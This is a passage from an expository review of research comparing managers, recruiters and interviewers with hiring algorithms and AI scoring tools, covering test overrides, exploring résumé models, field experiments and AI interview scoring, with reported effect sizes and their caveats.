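Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 7 percent less time than those of other managers at the same location. Controlling for the size and colour mix of the applicant pool, the hiring rate, local unemployment and location trends lowered this only to about 6 percent, or roughly six days for the median worker. Hires of managers at the 90th percentile of exceptions stayed about 15 percent less time than hires of managers at the 10th. With all the controls, the estimate is just under twice its standard error, so the true reduction per standard deviation could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 percent.

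The same pattern holds across locations. Adopting the test lengthened tenure by .23 log points, or about 26 percent, at locations with an average exception rate. Each additional standard deviation in the exception rate reduced that gain by .14 log points, so tenure rose about 10 percent at locations one standard deviation above the average and about 45 percent at those one standard deviation below.

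These comparisons concern managers and locations with many exceptions, and a manager with poor results overall can still have made some excellent exceptions. To examine the exceptions more directly, Hoffman and colleagues looked for applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and the firm hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed roughly 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows 12 percent longer, and those gaps are much less likely to be due to chance.

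The case against hiring reds over better-scoring applicants is therefore much stronger than the case against hiring yellows over greens. Even the comparison with reds is imperfect, because the passed-over applicants in it were all hired later and may have been better than those who were never hired. However, Hoffman and colleagues found no relation between how long workers waited to be hired and their tenure.

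### Objections

The most serious gap in the data is that the records show hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow, she appears to have made an exception when she had no choice. Locations with unattractive jobs would then show many exceptions and short tenures even if their managers followed the test. Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem, and accounting for local unemployment rates removes some of the rest. Hoffman and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, where a manager is less likely to have run out of greens. The loss grew to about 11 percent per standard deviation of exceptions. A few refusals could still force a yellow hire in such a pool, but if refusals were producing the result, the loss should have shrunk.

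Nobody assigned managers to applicant pools at random. A manager whose green applicants happened to be weak would be right to choose yellows, and her hires would still leave early. Averaging over a manager's pools (a mean of 18) reduces the influence of a bad month, but it does not help if, for instance, one recruiter at a site always handles the least popular line of work. The controls for type of position cover some of that. An experiment that gave only some managers discretion would settle the question, and Hoffman and colleagues say explicitly that they did not run one.

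Managers might also have good reason to ignore the test if it were less accurate at their location, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this. Greens stayed longer than yellows, and yellows longer than reds, at locations with high and low exception rates and in places with high and low unemployment. Greens and yellows hired by managers who made many exceptions lasted about as long as those hired by other managers, but the reds they hired did somewhat worse. If these managers were better at spotting good applicants with poor scores, their reds should have done better.

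The estimated loss in tenure depends somewhat on how one measures exceptions. As a check, Hoffman and colleagues gave each pool two points for a green hire and one for a yellow, then compared the total with either the highest possible or the total expected from random hiring. With all controls, the loss in tenure per standard deviation was about 7 percent when measured against the highest possible total, but 1.5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when measured against random hiring. The estimates for individual managers all have the same sign, but their size is uncertain.

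### Tenure and output

Managers who overruled the test were not giving up tenure in exchange for much faster workers. The data include output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who produced .11 fewer units per hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference is 2.3 percent of a standard deviation and is not statistically different from zero. The data rule out a gain larger than 1.7 percent of a standard deviation.

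The colours hardly predicted output either. Workers rated green produced 8.39 units per hour, those rated yellow 8.32 and those rated red 9.16, and the red group's lead vanished once the researchers compared workers within the same firm. The test mainly forecast who would stay, so the study mostly compares managers with an algorithm on the outcome the vendor built it to predict. Managers may have been looking for accuracy, politeness or reliable attendance, which the study did not measure.

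Managers' incentives may explain some of the exceptions. An employee of the vendor told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling vacancies, such as 20 new people starting on 1 March, and often have targets for short-term tenure. A recruiter who is three people short in late February has a good reason to hire an applicant with a yellow score who can start on Monday. In the model this counts as bias because the reason has nothing to do with the quality of the worker, but the firm created that incentive by setting the target.

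### How much discretion to allow

In the first version of their paper, in 2015, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that firms could improve their workforce by limiting managers' discretion. In the final version, they said that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, but concluded only that firms may want to consider limits, especially for managers who make many exceptions. They warned that limits could demoralize managers and would hurt those who do know something valuable.

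The more careful wording is right, because evidence of bias does not show that a firm would do better without discretion. In their model, a firm without discretion hires greens at random. Full discretion gives better hires than this when managers have little bias and good information, and worse hires when their bias is strong or their information poor. The biased manager in the invented example makes clearly worse hires than an unbiased one with the same insight, but her hires are still .09 standard deviations better than greens chosen at random, because her bias cancels only part of the benefit of her insight.

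Between the two extremes, the firm could, for example, let all three invented managers choose freely, but only among green applicants. The biased manager's hires would improve from .09 to .15. The ordinary unbiased judge would lose almost nothing, because she rarely hired yellows. The sharp judge would drop from .66 to .58. Leaving ordinary unbiased judges aside, a ban on exceptions improves hiring on average only if biased managers outnumber sharp ones by more than about four to three. The firm cannot tell the two apart by counting exceptions.

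Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, works out the best policy for a similar model in which the test gives a continuous score. Dividing his formula for how steeply hiring should rise with the score by how steeply it rises when the manager chooses freely gives

1 + m²/s²

For an unbiased manager this is 1, so the firm should let her decide. If her irrelevant preferences vary as much as her useful insight, the score should count twice as heavily as she would count it. For the biased manager in the example it should count 3.8 times as heavily, which with only two colours means hiring almost no yellows. A firm rarely knows s or m for a particular manager. Frankel finds that under certain conditions the best policy is then to set a minimum average test score for each manager's hires. She can still hire a low scorer if her other hires score high enough to keep the average up.

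### Later evidence on overruling

Studies of teachers mostly agree with the result. In Mexico, *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (Estrada, 2019) found that pupils learned considerably less from teachers the union hired at its own discretion than from teachers hired by a standardized exam. *Rule–based civil service* (Bedoya, de Hoyos and Estrada, 2023) found that new teachers' cognitive skills rose after a later reform made rule-based hiring compulsory, mainly because fewer came from the bottom of the skill range. The union hired by its own route and had no score to overrule, so these studies are about discretion in general. In Washington, DC, schools hired from a list of recommended applicants. *Teacher Applicant Hiring and Teacher Performance* reports that applicants' scores on written assessments, interviews and sample lessons strongly predicted how well they performed as teachers,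 but were only weakly related to which applicants on the list were hired.

Results can differ for promotions inside a firm, because the person choosing has watched the candidates work. Ho and Huang (2025), in *Selection and Sorting when Supervisors have Discretion*, ran field experiments in a Tanzanian garment factory that was choosing line workers to train as supervisors. Existing supervisors each referred up to two workers, and a randomly chosen group of them was offered a bonus, worth about 10 percent of a month's base wage, for referring good ones. This group's referrals scored 13 percent higher on an assessment of managerial skill than those of supervisors without a bonus. The supervisors therefore had useful private knowledge that they did not fully use until the firm paid them to. Line workers offered the same bonus did not refer better candidates.

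Ho and Huang estimate that supervisors' choices scored .5 to .7 standard deviations higher on the assessment than workers chosen by their performance records. However, emphasizing supervisors' referrals on the application form lowered the share of workers who applied by 6.5 percentage points, from 56 percent. Performance on the line also had no relation to managerial skill in this factory, so performance records were a weak benchmark for the supervisors' choices. A firm that had the assessment scores could have promoted workers by those instead.

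Researchers have studied overrides more directly outside employment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, during a period when their software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. The workers were more likely to override the score when it was badly miscalculated, so they did not simply defer to it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who set bail after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant private information and overreact less to striking events.

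An employer would find it hard to identify a similar tenth of its managers. The managers in the study of 15 firms made about 205 hires each, far more than most interviewers ever make. But completed tenures after the test was introduced averaged 116 days with a standard deviation of 138, so chance alone would typically move a manager's average over 205 hires by about 8 percent. That is more than the 6 percent loss associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exceptions.

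## Recruiters' résumé choices against machine-learned scores

Recruiters who sort résumés decide without meeting the applicants, whereas a manager who overrules a test score has usually interviewed the applicant. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied how recruiters at a Fortune 500 company screen applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Each opening draws about 200 applications, and the recruiters reject 95 percent of applicants based on their online applications. Employees interview the rest, and the firm hires about one interviewee in ten. Interviews take skilled employees away from their own work, so choosing interviewees better would save a lot of time.

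Li and colleagues had records of 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. They fitted two machine-learned scores to the first two years of data and worked out which of the 39,947 later applicants each score would have selected if it selected as many people per month as the recruiters had. The outcome was whether the firm would hire the applicant after an interview, which requires an offer and the applicant's acceptance. The outcome therefore depends mostly on other screeners' decisions, and the study measures job performance only for a small group.

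### Two models and a stand-in for the recruiters

The supervised model is a logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, with a penalty that drops weak predictors. Its inputs include degrees, work history, referrals, the type of job, race and gender. Li and colleagues fitted it only to the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in the first two years. Some vendors instead train a model to copy recruiters' interview decisions, or they count everyone the recruiters rejected as a failure, and both methods build the recruiters' mistakes into the score.

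Given one interviewee whom the firm hired and one whom it did not, the supervised model gives the hired one the higher score 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This corresponds to a correlation of about .26 between the score and the firm's judgement of an applicant's suitability, if both follow bell curves and the firm hires the top tenth.

A model of this kind favours backgrounds that have done well at the firm before. If the firm has interviewed few people with some other background, the model's estimate for them is shaky. If that estimate is also low, the model never picks them, and the firm never learns whether the estimate was wrong. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

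score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty grows as an applicant's traits depart from those of the average interviewee, especially on traits that vary little among past interviewees. For an applicant with a single yes-or-no trait that a proportion p of N past interviewees share, it is √((1 − p)/(N × p)). Suppose 26 of the 2,617 interviewees had studied theatre. The next theatre graduate gets a bonus of 1.96 × .195 = .38, while someone with a trait that half the interviewees share gets .04. Once the firm has interviewed another 100 theatre graduates, the bonus drops to .17, and by then the estimated chance reflects how those 100 did. The real model calculates the uncertainty from all traits at once.

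Both models re-estimate their weights after every 100 applicants, but they can learn only from people the recruiters interviewed. If the exploring model picks 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters interviewed five of them, it gets five new results. If those five were the best of the 50, its scores for the rest will be too high.

Recruiters record only a yes or a no for each applicant, so their decisions can't be used to rank the interviewees, who all got a yes. Li and colleagues therefore built a third model that predicts from the same data whether recruiters will interview an applicant, and used its output as a "human score". The model ranks a random interviewee above a random rejected applicant 77 percent of the time. In lens-model terms, it is a model of the judge. Such models were about as accurate as the experts themselves in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, so the human score is probably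 about as accurate as the recruiters.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The recruiters had rejected many of the applicants the models would have selected, so nobody knows how those applicants would have done in an interview. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It has the same cause as range restriction, but here it prevents a direct count of how many of the models' selections the firm would have hired. Li and colleagues tried three ways to address it.

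One comparison included only people the firm had interviewed, and compared the top half by human score with the top half by the supervised model's score. Only 37 percent of the people on either list were on both, hardly more than the 33 percent expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The firm hired 11 percent of the people on both lists, 7 percent of those only on the human list and 17 percent of those only on the model's list. Overall, it hired about 9 percent of the top half by human score and 14 percent of the top half by the model's score. For the top quarter, the figures were about 10 and 18 percent. The exploring model did about as well as the supervised one.

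This comparison is unfair to the recruiters because they chose the interviewees. The resulting range restriction weakens the measured predictive power of their score more than that of the models' scores. Recruiters might also be most useful for rejecting very weak applicants, who are not interviewed and so are left out of the comparison.

The next approach was to estimate the missing outcomes from similar people. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each one they interview stands in for 20. The estimated hire rate for a model's picks is then

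(sum over its interviewed picks of: 1 if hired, 0 if not, divided by the chance of an interview) ÷ number of picks

In an invented example, a model picks 100 applicants with a conventional profile and 100 with an unusual one. Recruiters had interviewed 50 of the conventional group, and the firm hired 5 of them. They had interviewed only 5 of the unusual group, and the firm hired 2. Scaling each group's hires up to all 100 applicants gives an estimate of 5 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 50 hires from 200 picks, or 25 percent. If one of the two hires from the unusual group had failed the interview, the estimate would fall to 15 percent.

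By this method, the firm would have hired an estimated 32 percent of the supervised model's picks and 27 percent of the exploring model's. It actually hired 10 percent of the recruiters' picks. To fill 100 jobs, the firm would need about 1,000 interviews if recruiters chose the applicants, 370 if the exploring model did and 310 if the supervised model did.

The estimate assumes that the data include everything important that recruiters saw. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because the firm's software reduces each application to a fixed set of fields, so recruiters generally see no cover letter or formatting. Recruiters do see the name of a university, while the models use only its rank and type, but adding finer detail did not make the models more accurate.

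The direction of the gain is more credible than its size. If the firm would hire a tenth of applicants picked at random, then with a correlation of .26, interviewing the top 5.7 percent should produce a hire rate of about 22 percent. The models were also given the type of job each person had applied for, and they had to match the recruiters' number of interviews for each month but not for each type of job. Some of their advantage could therefore come from shifting interviews towards jobs that are easier to get.

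### Strict and lenient screeners

The remaining approach relies on the firm assigning applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters are much more generous than others. Among the 54 who screened more than 50 applications, the recruiter at the 75th percentile passed 50 percent more applicants than the one at the 25th. If recruiters can tell strong résumés from weak ones, the strict ones should pass mainly strong applicants, and the firm should hire a larger share of the applicants they pass.

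Li and colleagues found that applicants passed by strict recruiters did no better than those passed by lenient ones, and perhaps slightly worse. The result was similar with and without controls for the applicants' traits, so strict recruiters were no better at using the recorded information or at noticing things that weren't recorded.

The test is not very sensitive, though. Suppose recruiters' judgements correlated .20 with suitability. If a recruiter who passes 5 percent of applicants sees 10 percent of those hired, one who passes 14 percent would see about 8.4 percent hired. Noise could hide a difference that small, so the result makes a strong skill at reading résumés unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

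Random assignment also makes it possible to study borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Among these applicants, the firm hired 8.5 percent of those in the upper half of the supervised model's scores and 5.6 percent of those in the lower half. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5 and 6.3 percent. The gaps are about as large as their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. Even if the gaps are real, a firm that followed the models only in borderline cases would gain far less than the increase from 10 to 32 percent implies.

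### Black and Hispanic applicants

The models' picks had similar hire rates but very different backgrounds.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' picks | Supervised model's picks | Exploring model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9% | 4% | 24% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hire rate after an interview | unknown | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

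The supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model was not designed to increase diversity, but it added slightly larger bonuses on average to the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants because their combinations of traits were rarer among past interviewees. These bonuses would shrink as interview results came in, and the gain in diversity would fade if these applicants did badly. Their share of the exploring model's picks did not fall over the 16 months of the test.

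Li and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they steadily raised the hire rate of Black applicants. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely picked Black applicants and so had few results to learn from. When they lowered a minority group's hire rate instead, the exploring model picked far fewer of its members.

An employer could object to giving a model applicants' race, since American regulators look for employers who treat applicants differently because of it. When the exploring model was not given race, ethnicity or gender, 14 percent of its picks were Black or Hispanic, still more than the recruiters' 9 percent, and its picks' estimated hire rate fell only a little. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. The model could no longer see that an applicant was Asian, as most were, so Asian applicants with unusual schools and jobs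 received larger exploration bonuses.

A quota worked less well. When Li and colleagues made the supervised model pick from each group in proportion to its share of applicants, the estimated hire rate dropped to about 10 percent, the same as the recruiters'. Because applicants arrive continuously, the quota made the model pick about one Black or Hispanic person from every 100 applicants, however strong the candidates were at the time. The exploring model could pick several from one batch and none from the next.

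### Job performance in the same firm

A recruiter could reasonably pass over applicants who would easily pass the interviews if she were looking for the few who would excel in the job. Li and colleagues had little data to test this. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the first two years, only 296 had job performance ratings. Their analysis of top mid-year review ratings, which 13 percent of workers receive, covered 180 people, and their analysis of promotions covered 233.

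The numbers below show how the chance of a top rating or a promotion changes with each score. Standard errors are in brackets. Li and colleagues also built a version of each model that predicts offers, whether or not the applicant accepted.

| Score | Top rating (180 people) | Promotion (233 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | −.282 (.116) | −.096 (.078) |
| Supervised model, predicting hires | .079 (.103) | .082 (.064) |
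| Supervised model, predicting offers | .168 (.080) | −.017 (.054) |
| Exploring model, predicting hires | .038 (.106) | .161 (.062) |
| Exploring model, predicting offers | .163 (.085) | −.025 (.058) |

The people recruiters would have most wanted to interview were less likely to get a top rating. The coefficient of −.282 is 2.4 times its standard error and corresponds to a correlation of about −.18, with a plausible range from −.32 to −.03. The estimate is based on about 23 people with top ratings, if the 13 percent rate of top ratings holds in this group.

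Those people had also passed through very strict selection, which lowers measured validity, as it did for the algorithm in the example with 1,000 applicants. Suppose that résumé judgement has a validity of .15 among all applicants, a later interview has a validity of .42, and the two correlate at .30. If the firm interviews the 5 percent of applicants whose résumés are judged best and hires the tenth of them who do best in the interview, the validity of résumé judgement among the people hired is about .02.

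Selection can therefore make a useful résumé judgement look worthless, though it does not by itself produce a correlation of −.18. The rest may be due to chance, or to something unusual about the workers whose ratings the firm had on file. The correlation is evidence against the idea that recruiters were giving up easy hires to get better workers, which should have produced a positive coefficient, but it is too weak to show that recruiters prefer worse workers.

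The evidence that the models pick better workers is even weaker. Two of their eight coefficients are more than twice their standard errors, and they are for different models and different outcomes. Scores from the supervised model that produced the estimated 32 percent hire rate are not significantly related to ratings or promotions. The study therefore supports using such a model to save interviewers' time, but does not show whether the people it picks would do the job better.

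### Recruiters judging software engineers

At the firm Li studied, recruiters' accuracy had to be estimated from a model of their past choices. *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, a 2024 experiment by Aline Lerner and Peter Bergman, asked recruiters for predictions directly. Lerner runs interviewing.io, where software engineers practise technical interviews, and Bergman is a co-author of *Hiring as Exploration*. In the experiment, 76 technical recruiters each looked at about 30 engineers' résumés, making nearly 2,200 judgements of more than 1,000 résumés. They said whether they would interview each engineer and estimated the engineer's chance of passing a technical interview, and they earned extra money for accurate predictions. The outcome measure was whether the engineer passed their first practice interview on the site.

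The recruiters chose to interview 62 percent of the engineers, and their choices matched the outcome 55 percent of the time. Among engineers they gave a 0 to 5 percent chance of passing, 47 percent passed, compared with 64 percent of those they gave a 95 to 100 percent chance. The overall pass rate presumably lies between those two figures, so saying yes to every résumé might have been about as accurate.

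Two recruiters who judged the same résumé made the same choice 64 percent of the time. If each said yes to 62 percent of résumés at random, they would agree 53 percent of the time, so the résumé accounts for only a little of the agreement. Their estimates of a candidate's chance of passing differed by 41 percentage points on average. About ten years earlier, Lerner had found equally weak agreement in *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, with a kappa of .13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

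Recruiters also misdescribed their own reasons. They most often said they rejected an engineer for a missing skill, but the best predictor of rejection was never having worked at a well-known technology company. The professors in Roose and Doherty's study of salaries were similarly poor at stating how much weight they gave each factor. The median judgement took 31 seconds, and judgements that took longer than 45 seconds were more accurate. Slowing down may help, or some résumés may both hold recruiters' attention and be easier to judge.

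Lerner and Bergman trained two off-the-shelf machine-learning models on data about other engineers. The data included years of experience, whether the engineer had worked at a top firm or attended a top school, race, gender and interview results. On new résumés, both models predicted more accurately than the recruiters, and one did so for both weak and strong engineers. The recruiters had more information than the models, so this is another case of people combining information poorly rather than lacking it.

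However, a practice interview measures how well someone interviews, not how well they do the job. Interviewing.io reports that engineers who pass one are more likely to work later at a leading technology company, but this again measures who gets hired. The company also sells these interviews, so it has an interest in showing that résumés are a poor guide.

### Interviewing the applicants recruiters rejected

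A firm can avoid the missing-outcome problem by interviewing some of the people its recruiters would reject. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill 2020) reports a field experiment that did this for software engineering jobs at a large multinational company. An algorithm learned from four years of applications to predict who would get a job offer, then scored about 40,000 new applicants. It gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A computer picked half of these at random to get an interview automatically, and recruiters handled the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

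Recruiters alone interviewed about 50 percent of the applicants in their half. The automatic interviews raised this to about 80 percent, and the remaining 20 percent had withdrawn. The extra 30 percent are the applicants whom the algorithm favoured and the recruiters would have rejected. Their success rate is

(offer rate in the automatic half − offer rate in the recruiters' half) ÷ (interview rate in the automatic half − interview rate in the recruiters' half)

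The result was 37 percent, so the automatic interviews led to about 11 more offers per 100 applicants. According to Cowgill's summary, the extra applicants were 14 percent more likely to pass than those both the algorithm and the recruiters favoured, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. About 87 percent of them accepted.

Cowgill also measured the new employees' work after they were hired, which makes this study more relevant to job performance than the other résumé studies. The extra hires were .2 to .4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted per day. Employees had little reason to pad their work, because colleagues review all code and the company doesn't pay for volume. But line counts don't measure most of what makes an engineer valuable, such as design and helping others.

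This figure is based on only about 39 hires. Of 400 people (half of 800), 30 percent, or about 120, got an interview only because of the algorithm. A 37 percent offer rate gives about 44 offers, and an 87 percent acceptance rate gives those 39 hires. Chance alone would typically move the average of 39 people by .16 standard deviations. The March 2020 draft also has placeholders for some of the comparison figures, so its precise numbers deserve less weight than its design.

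After seeing that the algorithm had approved an applicant, recruiters agreed in 85 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent when they judged without knowing its decision. They also rated these applicants from 1 to 5. The ratings helped somewhat to predict who would pass the interviews, but not once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. Recruiters knew that the algorithm had approved everyone they rated, which may have made their ratings less informative.

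Cowgill's algorithm learned from the recruiters' own history, and its designers coded everyone who had not received an offer as a failure, the shortcut that Li and colleagues avoided. Cowgill's explanation for its success is that human inconsistency works like an accidental experiment. Suppose that 30 percent of candidates from little-known colleges would pass an interview and 10 percent of candidates from famous ones. Biased recruiters, choosing between one of each, pick the little-known college a share q of the time. The recorded success rates are then

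little-known: q × .30

famous: (1 − q) × .10

The algorithm will favour candidates from little-known colleges if recruiters give such candidates a chance in more than a quarter of cases. If recruiters do so in a third of cases, perhaps because they are in a good mood, their choices produce data that correct their bias. If they do so in only a tenth, the algorithm always picks the famous college, which is worse than what the recruiters did. At the firm Cowgill studied, the gains came mainly from applicants without elite degrees, referrals or experience whom recruiters had treated inconsistently in the past.

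The algorithm started from more than a million possible variables, mostly words in the résumés, but a simple regression with a few variables achieved 70 to 90 percent of the gain in productivity. As with the psychologists' ratings, most of the advantage came from weighting a few factors well.

### Loan officers in Kyrgyzstan

*Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2025) compared the later job performance of loan officers chosen by a model and by managers at a microfinance company in Kyrgyzstan. The preregistered plan, *Finding the best employees* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2021), was to survey about 1,000 current employees on risk-taking, patience, trust, personality and reasoning, and to train a model on their answers and personnel records. All candidates would then answer the survey and have their usual interviews. The model would decide on every second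 candidate and managers on the others, with at least 100 hires planned in each group.

The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it predicted whether an employee would earn a bonus in the first year. *Improving AI Hiring*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, reports that the model was 65.1 percent accurate with demographic data alone and 69.7 percent accurate with the survey answers added. The most useful answers were self-reported risk aversion, patience and confidence in one's answers to a reasoning test. Unpaid questions worked as a substitute for paying people according to their choices, which economists often do to get honest answers.

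How to interpret those percentages depends on how many employees earn a bonus. If half do, and the model predicts a bonus for half, the percentages correspond to correlations of about .46 and .58. If 65 percent do, the model with demographic data is no more accurate than guessing that everyone will get one. The gain from the survey, about 5 more correct predictions per 100 employees, is easier to interpret.

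Real applicants have a reason to give flattering answers to the survey. Some did, for instance by reporting less neuroticism, but the model's predictions of who would earn a bonus remained accurate.

The model's advantage over the managers was small, and Dargnies and colleagues call hiring by the model "marginally more efficient". Its hires were significantly more likely to earn a bonus only when the comparison was limited to people still at the company when it decided on bonuses. That restriction can mislead because employers also care about hires who quit, and a hiring method that leads more weak employees to quit early will look better among those who remain.

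It makes sense that this gain is smaller than the résumé studies suggest. The managers interviewed their candidates, whereas recruiters in the résumé studies had only the résumés. The outcome was also a year of work, which is harder to predict than another interviewer's opinion.

### Language models as résumé screeners

The models described so far all needed data on past applicants. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can rate a résumé from written instructions alone, so it appeals to employers who have no such data.

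Much of the research on such ratings does not check them against later job performance. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni ran a randomized experiment on how closely AI hiring decisions match human ones, reported in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*. A close match would be weak evidence that the AI chooses well if the recruiters were as inaccurate as those in Lerner and Bergman's experiment. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes bias tests of five leading language models and recommends careful piloting and human oversight. Bias matters in its own right, but testing for it does not show which candidates would have done the job well.

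*AI Integration in Hiring* is a registered randomized trial designed to check this more directly. People and an AI system both score CVs, and the researchers intend to collect performance reviews 3, 6 and 12 months after hiring, along with tenure and managers' satisfaction. Estimating a validity to within about .10 either way takes performance ratings for about 400 hires. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, which hired 0.6 percent of its applicants, 400 hires would mean about 67,000 applications.

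## Job interviews scored by people and by AI

Candidates who pass résumé screening usually face an interview, which software can now score or conduct. Scoring software usually works from a transcript of answers the candidate has already given. Interviewing software asks questions aloud, follows up on the answers, and may leave the rating to a person. An employer can use either kind without the other, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that a fluent AI interview can still ask irrelevant questions or reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job.

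### What a scoring model copies

A developer building a model to score interviews needs past interviews, each paired with an answer to be treated as correct. That answer can be an expert's rating of the interview or a later outcome, such as a supervisor's rating of the person hired.

Experts' ratings are easier to get than measures of job performance. Experts can rate every interview, including those of people the employer rejected, which avoids the selective labels problem. But a model trained on these ratings learns to predict the experts' judgements, like the models in the lens-model studies, so it will reproduce any errors the experts share, such as overrating confident talkers.

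A model that scores interview transcripts can remove the noise that makes experts' ratings differ. If two experts' ratings correlate .66, a model that reproduced exactly the part they agree on would have 1/√.66, or 1.23, times the validity of a single expert. For structured interviews, that would raise the average uncorrected correlation with job performance from .32 to .39. The model could do even better if a candidate's face or accent sways the experts, because a transcript contains neither.

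A model trained on later outcomes could in principle correct the shared errors too, by finding that confident talkers do no better at work. But few applicants have such outcomes. The company that Li and colleagues studied had 296 performance ratings. With thousands of possible words in an answer and only a few hundred noisy ratings, a model is at serious risk of overfitting.

### Recruiters and a commercial tool on the same interviews

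Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared recruiters with a widely used commercial tool of the first type. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for programmers, web designers and content creators. Candidates answered five standard questions on an interview platform, such as one about a time they had pursued a difficult goal. They had a minute to practise each question and up to two minutes to record an answer. The main analysis covers 1,019 people who finished.

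The platform's tool scores only the transcript. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and a simpler program records which words occur. A ridge regression, which shrinks its weights to limit overfitting, then combines both into a score. The vendor fitted the regression to expert ratings of more than 125,000 interviews, not to job outcomes. Two or three experts rated each interview, and they met regularly to align their standards.

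Four experienced recruiters from a professional firm watched or listened to the same interviews that the tool scored, and used the same scoring guide. For each answer, the recruiters and the tool both rated communication and one other quality, such as adaptability or composure. Both overall scores were averages of these ratings, so the study compares only how well the recruiters and the tool rated the answers.

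All four recruiters rated the same 100 candidates, and their scores correlated .66 with each other. The AI scores correlated only .43 with the recruiters' scores, so the tool was not simply scoring candidates as another recruiter would.

### What the scores predicted a year later

About a year after the applications, Avery and colleagues found around 80 percent of the candidates on LinkedIn. They recorded whether each person had a new employer or job title, whether those who had been unemployed now had work, and whether the latest title was senior. They had planned the first two measures in advance and added the third later.

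The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose with each one-standard-deviation increase in the score. Standard errors are in brackets. The "together" columns come from regressions that include both scores.

| Outcome | AI alone | Recruiters alone | AI, together | Recruiters, together | Variance explained by AI alone | Variance explained by recruiters alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
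| New job or role | .072 (.018) | .039 (.017) | .068 (.020) | .009 (.020) | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| From unemployed to employed | .079 (.029) | .012 (.027) | .088 (.033) | −.020 (.032) | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Senior title | .061 (.021) | −.012 (.020) | .077 (.023) | −.040 (.023) | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The paper's text gives .095 for the first coefficient, but only the table's .072 fits an explained variance of 2 percent.

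Both scores were weak predictors. The variance they explained in who found a new job corresponds to a correlation of about .14 for the AI and .08 for the recruiters. About 44 percent of candidates found a new job or role. The coefficients imply a rate of about 54 percent among the fifth with the highest AI scores and 49 percent among the fifth the recruiters rated highest. A commercial résumé screener that used no interview had a coefficient of .054 among the people who completed an interview, so it predicted new jobs at least as well as the recruiters did.

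The gap between the AI and the recruiters is also uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level for a new job and for leaving unemployment. For a new job, the gap grows from .033 to .058 when the regression includes both scores. This increase is not additional evidence of a difference, because putting two standardized scores that correlate .43 in the same regression divides the gap between their coefficients by 1 − .43.

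If the gap is real, removing the noise in the recruiters' scores would explain only part of it. A perfect copy of what the recruiters agreed on would correlate about .10 with new jobs, still below the AI's .14. The AI's score was far from a perfect copy, and if it had predicted new jobs only through what these recruiters agreed on, its correlation would have been .43 × .08 ÷ .66, or about .05. The AI's score therefore either reflected something the recruiters missed or did better by chance in this sample. Avery and colleagues think it captured soft skills and potential that people overlook. Alternatively, the vendor's experts, who met to align their standards, may have been better judges than the four recruiters, who earned a fixed wage.

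The comparison also mixes a difference in who judged with a difference in what information they had. The recruiters heard voices and often saw faces, whereas the tool had only words. If recruiters had also rated the transcripts, Avery and colleagues could have checked whether the extra information was misleading the recruiters, as it misled the students who interviewed other students.

### Why these outcomes are not job performance

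None of the three outcomes measures job performance. The first counts a programmer who stayed with a good employer as a failure and one who left for a worse job as a success. Finding a job also depends on other employers' interviewers, so a tool that copies expert interview raters may be good at finding people who interview well, whether or not they do the job well.

Seniority is an even weaker measure of success because a candidate's title a year later depends heavily on experience gained before applying. When Avery and colleagues controlled for experience, education, employment and type of job, the share of variance explained rose from 1.4 to 12 percent, and the AI's coefficient was significant only at the 10 percent level.

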